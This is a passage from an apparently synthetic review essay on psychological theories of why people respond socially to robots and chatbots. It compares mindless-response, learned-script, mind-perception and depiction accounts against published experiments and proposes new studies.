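Gambino and colleagues keep the idea of mindlessness but drop the assumption that people draw only on scripts learned from dealing with other people. When Nass began his research, few people had dealt with a machine that behaved socially. Many now talk to one every day and have had time to learn how such encounters go. Someone who barks a command at a voice assistant may therefore be following a script as automatically as someone who thanks it.

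Studies that follow people over time find that their responses change. Gambino and colleagues cite one in which children became less social towards robots, and another in which people who didn't trust a smartphone agent at first came to trust it over two months. The theory is compatible with both of these opposite changes because it doesn't specify what the scripts contain. Gambino and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a first step is to find out which scripts people have.

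Experience with computers doesn't always make people less responsive to them. According to Lombard and Xu, Johnson and colleagues found in 2004 that people with more computer experience responded more positively to flattery from a computer. If people simply became less responsive to machines as they got used to them, the experienced users should have responded less positively. A theory of learned scripts can explain the result, but only by assuming that experienced users had learned to take a computer's praise seriously.

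The theory makes one unusual, testable prediction. Gambino and colleagues suggest that habits might also spread in the other direction, so that people begin to treat each other as they treat machines. If months of giving curt orders to a voice assistant made people curter with waiters, mind perception would be a poor explanation for the change, because people's beliefs about what waiters feel would not have changed.

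### Stronger and weaker cues

Lombard and Xu try to specify what "enough cues" means. Their *primary* cues are the ones they think evolution has made people especially sensitive to, such as a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and the shape of a human or an animal. Any one of these should be enough to make a machine seem like a social actor. *Secondary* cues, including size, movement, language and a machine-sounding voice, are not enough by themselves. The quality of the cues should matter more than the number.

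Lombard and Xu classify language as a secondary cue, which contradicts Reeves and Nass, who thought plain text was enough. Their classification fits the failure to replicate the politeness experiment, in which the computer communicated only through text. It fits less well with the grief over GPT-4o, which many people knew mainly through text. But Lombard and Xu also say that warm, informal language has a stronger effect than formal language, and that the ability to respond to a user should be enough on its own to evoke a social response. Unlike the 1994 tutor, which avoided even the word "I", a modern chatbot has both.

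The claim that one primary cue is sufficient looks too strong if it covers every kind of social response. Pepper had a face, a voice, gestures and a humanlike shape, but the students in Munich were not detectably more polite when Pepper itself asked for their opinion. The claim could still hold if Pepper evoked some other social response. Lombard and Xu allow for this, since they count even the eerie feeling that some humanlike robots cause as a sign that people perceive a social actor. They also argue that treating machines differently from humans doesn't refute their theory, because people treat children differently from strangers. With such a broad definition, it is difficult to think of a reaction to a robot that would count against the theory.

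They propose that people respond mindlessly to machines with many strong social cues, such as a lifelike android, but need deliberate imagination to see a social actor in something with few cues, as when a driver names a beloved car. If so, a distracting task should weaken people's response to the car but not to the android. *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users' Social Response to Emerging Technologies*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, describes earlier findings on whether these responses are mindless or deliberate as mixed, as would be expected if the answer depends on the machine.

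### How much people think a machine feels

Research on mind perception starts from people's beliefs rather than from cues. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, describe the best-known study, by Gray, Gray and Wegner in 2007. People rated 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot. The ratings covered two dimensions. *Experience* is the capacity for states such as hunger, pain and fear, and *agency* includes self-control, morality and memory. People rated the robot moderate on agency but low on experience.

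If concern depends on experience, a machine won't get more sympathy just for being clever. If researchers showed two groups the same robot making the same plea, but persuaded only one group that it could feel fear, that group should show more concern. The sacrifice dilemmas with humanoid robots had a result of this kind, but the participants only read stories. Eng, Chi and Gray, replying to Clark and Fischer, cite a study at a hotel staffed by robots, in which guests liked the robots more and forgave their mistakes more readily when the robots seemed more capable of feeling. That shows an effect on how well guests accepted the robots, which may not involve pity.

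How many people say machines feel depends on whom researchers ask and how they phrase the question. In a study by Kahn and colleagues, which Clark and Fischer discuss, 90 children and teenagers aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall. Sixty percent said it had feelings, but only 14% called it a living being, while 48% said it was not one and 38% wouldn't commit. Adults in other studies were more sceptical, including the chatbot users Cao and colleagues interviewed and the Americans who could earn a bonus by harming GPT-4o.

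But those Americans gave up the bonus slightly more than half the time. This seems to contradict the idea that concern follows belief, since they showed a good deal of concern for something they doubted could suffer. Doubt isn't certainty, though. Let *p* be the probability that someone assigns to the model's suffering, and *h* the amount she would pay to spare a being that certainly suffers. If she cares only about the expected harm, she should give up a bonus of *b* whenever

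*p* × *h* > *b*.

Suppose the bonus is 10 cents and *h* is 5 dollars. She should then refuse the bonus if she thinks there is more than a 2% chance that the model suffers. Yes-or-no surveys would count her among those who don't believe that AI can feel. To test the account properly, researchers would have to ask for probabilities.

It is also uncertain whether the belief that a robot can feel comes before concern for it or after, since watching a robot being mistreated can make it seem more capable of emotion. Only experiments that change the belief can show which comes first.

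Bigman, Surdel and Ferguson, in another reply to Clark and Fischer, see no need for a special theory of robots. People vary in how much humanity they see in pets, fictional characters and even members of other human groups, and these judgements can change during a conversation. Bigman and colleagues think the difference between how people perceive humans and robots is mostly one of degree, which would be a simpler explanation than a theory with separate rules for machines. But they concede that their account doesn't explain why people sometimes seem to suspend their disbelief knowingly.

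### Feeling for a character

Clark and Fischer think people perceive a robot at three levels. With the robot dinosaur Pleo, these would be the plastic and motors, the same object seen as a model of a baby dinosaur, and the imaginary dinosaur that the model depicts. People who play with Pleo pretend to interact with the imaginary dinosaur, as a child does with a doll or an adult with a ventriloquist's dummy, while remaining aware of the motors.

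This explains some answers that otherwise look contradictory. In the Robovie study, 89% of the participants said that a person could sell the robot. Since 60% said it had feelings, at least

60 + 89 − 100 = 49%

must have said both. Clark and Fischer suggest that the character has the feelings and the machine is for sale. They find the same double view among owners of Aibo, a robot dog made by Sony. In an online forum, owners called Aibo a pal or a member of the family, but 75% of the postings also contained words such as "battery", "toy" or "computer".

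The emotions are real. Clark and Fischer cite an experiment in which 150 women watched a five-minute clip from the film *Steel Magnolias*, and about one in five cried. They were sad for a mother who had lost her daughter, and did not need to believe that the actress had lost one. Similarly, people who watch the Pleo being strangled can pity the dinosaur while knowing that only a toy has been damaged.

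Because pretending is partly voluntary, people should differ in whether they do it and be able to stop at any moment. Clark and Fischer report that 97% of the young people in the Robovie study returned the robot's greeting, compared with 78% of people greeted by a serving robot in the lobby of a Danish concert hall and 40% of those greeted by a robotic wheelchair in a laboratory. One Danish woman raised her glass and answered the serving robot's "Cheers", then turned to her friends and spoke to them in Danish while still looking at the robot. She probably wouldn't have ignored a human waiter in that way. But the robots and settings differed, and graded cues could also explain the percentages.

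Clark and Fischer's distinctive prediction is that people will feel for the character a robot portrays but make practical decisions based on the robot as an object. They imagine a woman who sees a forklift truck injure a man's arm. She would run to help him and call an ambulance. If the truck hit a robot instead, she would take her time and tell the owner.

### Objections to the depiction account

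Blatter and Weber-Guskar, two philosophers who replied to Clark and Fischer, object that the woman with the forklift is invented, and that real people act on their feelings for robots. Soldiers have risked their lives to save robots they worked with, whereas cinema audiences don't try to rescue the characters on the screen. If the soldiers' feelings were only the kind people have about fiction, they should have influenced behaviour much less. Blatter and Weber-Guskar suggest that people can separate the character from the machine in thought but not always in feeling, especially when the robot is in front of them.

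Clark and Fischer answer that fiction also makes people act. When Clark watches crime films at home, he sometimes shouts "Watch out!" at the characters. But he risks nothing by shouting, while a soldier who runs into danger may die. The soldiers could also have had practical reasons, since a bomb-disposal robot protects the people who work with it. People who gave up money to spare GPT-4o are a better example for the critics, though the sums were small.

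Eng, Chi and Gray argue that people treat robots as real social agents. They compare a robot to an actor dressed as a werewolf in a haunted house. Visitors know he isn't a werewolf, but this makes little difference once he chases them down a dark corridor. Eng, Chi and Gray also cite the robot cat that begged not to be switched off, because participants argued with it and apologized to it. (They attribute the result to the wrong paper and describe it as a repetition of Milgram's study.) But every participant switched the cat off, as Clark and Fischer would expect of people who felt sorry for a character and knew that the object was a machine.

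Clark and Fischer reply that seeing a robot "as" a real agent implies that it isn't one. That is a poor argument, because someone can see a real dog as a real dog. The dispute is about what people believe at the time, and the definition of "real" can't settle it.

Caruana and Cross point out that a robot's controls are hidden, unlike a puppet's strings, and that many users wrongly believe a robot acts on its own. Someone who thinks the robot really is afraid isn't pretending, so the depiction account covers at most people who know what the machine is. That includes most participants in the experiments on empathy, but perhaps not a small child or a confused patient in a care home.

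*Who's there*, another reply, argues that all social interaction involves depicting social roles. A waiter plays a role, and customers respond to it without knowing much about the man. If so, depiction isn't what distinguishes a robot from a person. Clark and Fischer could answer that the waiter still has feelings of his own when he drops the role, while the robot's character has only a machine behind it. That answer depends on what people think can feel, which brings Clark and Fischer's account closer to mind perception.

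Bartneck, who ran the robot shock experiments, complains that Clark and Fischer's theory has too many concepts and doesn't say precisely how they are related, so nobody can test it as a whole. He also thinks Clark and Fischer misrepresent their rivals Reeves and Nass, who he says would not have agreed that media are literally the same as real life. The second complaint is weaker, because Reeves and Nass themselves summed up the equation as "media equal real life".

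Asking people whether they are pretending may not help. Rueben (2023) argues in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult* that people may find it hard, or even impossible, to reflect on how they perceive a robot, so their reports could be incomplete or wrong. Clark and Fischer reply that people need no extra reflection at each step, because once engaged with a robot they can stay engaged, just as readers of a novel stay immersed from one sentence to the next. This defends the theory, but if people can pretend without reflecting on it, their pretence will often look just like a mindless response.

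### What the experiments fit

The table compares the four accounts with four results from earlier experiments. It groups learned scripts and graded cues because both accounts predict that responses will vary with the machine and the user.

| Result | Mindless response | Learned scripts, graded cues | Mind perception | Depiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A virtual victim distresses people, but most go on shocking her | Explains the distress; going on would take effort | Fits if her cues were weaker than a real person's | Explains going on better than the distress | Fits well |
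| An AI label weakens responses to the same words without ending them | Doesn't explain the weakening | Fits | Fits | Explains what remains |
| The politeness effect doesn't replicate | Counts against it | Fits | No clear prediction | Fits if people no longer play along |
| People report less empathy for a robot they built than for a human partner | Expects a gap only if the robot gives too few cues | Fits | Fits | No clear prediction |

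The shock experiment is weaker evidence against the mindless account than it may seem, because some participants had to keep reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening, which sounds like the effort that Reeves and Nass describe. The depiction account explains the same behaviour more simply. People who can't bear a horror film cover their eyes or leave, and the six participants who stopped may have done so for similar reasons. The distress is harder to explain by mind perception, because the researchers had told everyone that the woman was virtual. Defenders of that account would have to say that participants kept some doubt about whether she could suffer, or that their distress was not concern for her.

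The clearest evidence against the strong version of the mindless account comes from labelling the same text as written by a person or by an AI. The cues in the text stay the same, so a difference in response must come from what people believe about the author. Learned scripts and mind perception both explain the difference, since the word "AI" could activate a habit for dealing with machines or lead people to ascribe less feeling to the author. However, the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasized shared feelings or care, which favours mind perception, because a general habit for dealing with AI should have weakened the effect of every comforting reply.

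The failed replication is less useful for choosing between the explanations. If the original effect was small or absent, as seems likely, none of them has to explain why it disappeared. The gap between the LEGO dog and the human partner doesn't help much either. The dog didn't speak or respond to anyone, so the gap could be due to its lack of social cues or to its limited apparent capacity to feel.

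The grief of chatbot users fits Clark and Fischer's depiction account in a way they did not have in mind. They say people recognize both the character and the *authorities* responsible for the depiction, such as a puppeteer or a manufacturer. Users who stayed loyal to a companion while blaming the company for changing it were making this distinction. But people make a similar distinction when they blame a hospital for how it treats a friend, who is real, so the distinction alone doesn't show that the users were pretending.

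### Experiments that could separate them

Mind perception and depiction are both consistent with people being upset about a robot and still switching it off. To test between the two explanations, researchers could have a robot make the same plea to everyone. They would tell half the participants that the robot certainly has no feelings, and the other half that some scientists think it may. Within each half, they would invite some people to play along with the robot's character and ask the others to watch for technical faults. If mind perception is right, what people hear about the robot's feelings should change their concern, above all when sparing the robot costs them money. If depiction is right, the invitation to play along should matter more, and people should pity the robot even when they are certain it feels nothing.

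Such an experiment would need more participants than most of those on robots. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

2 × (2.8 / 0.3)² ≈ 174 people,

or roughly 350 in total for each of the two comparisons. Both comparisons can use the same 350 people, but finding out whether one factor changes the effect of the other would take many more.

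Researchers could test whether the response is mindless by having half of the participants memorize a long number while a robot pleads with them. If people respond out of habits they learned with other people, the distraction should make them kinder to the robot. If they have learned scripts for machines, the effect should depend on experience, because distracted people who use voice assistants every day would fall back on their habits for machines, while beginners would fall back on their habits for people. If people have to imagine a character deliberately, the distraction should weaken their sympathy. Clark and Fischer regard some of this imagining as automatic, so their theory makes a less definite prediction.

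Researchers could also find out whom people have in mind when they respond. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave all participants the same session with a computer, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. Researchers could do the same with a robot that begs. If people who think of the programmers feel less pity and more annoyance at being manipulated than people who think of the robot, the robot's words alone can't explain the pity.
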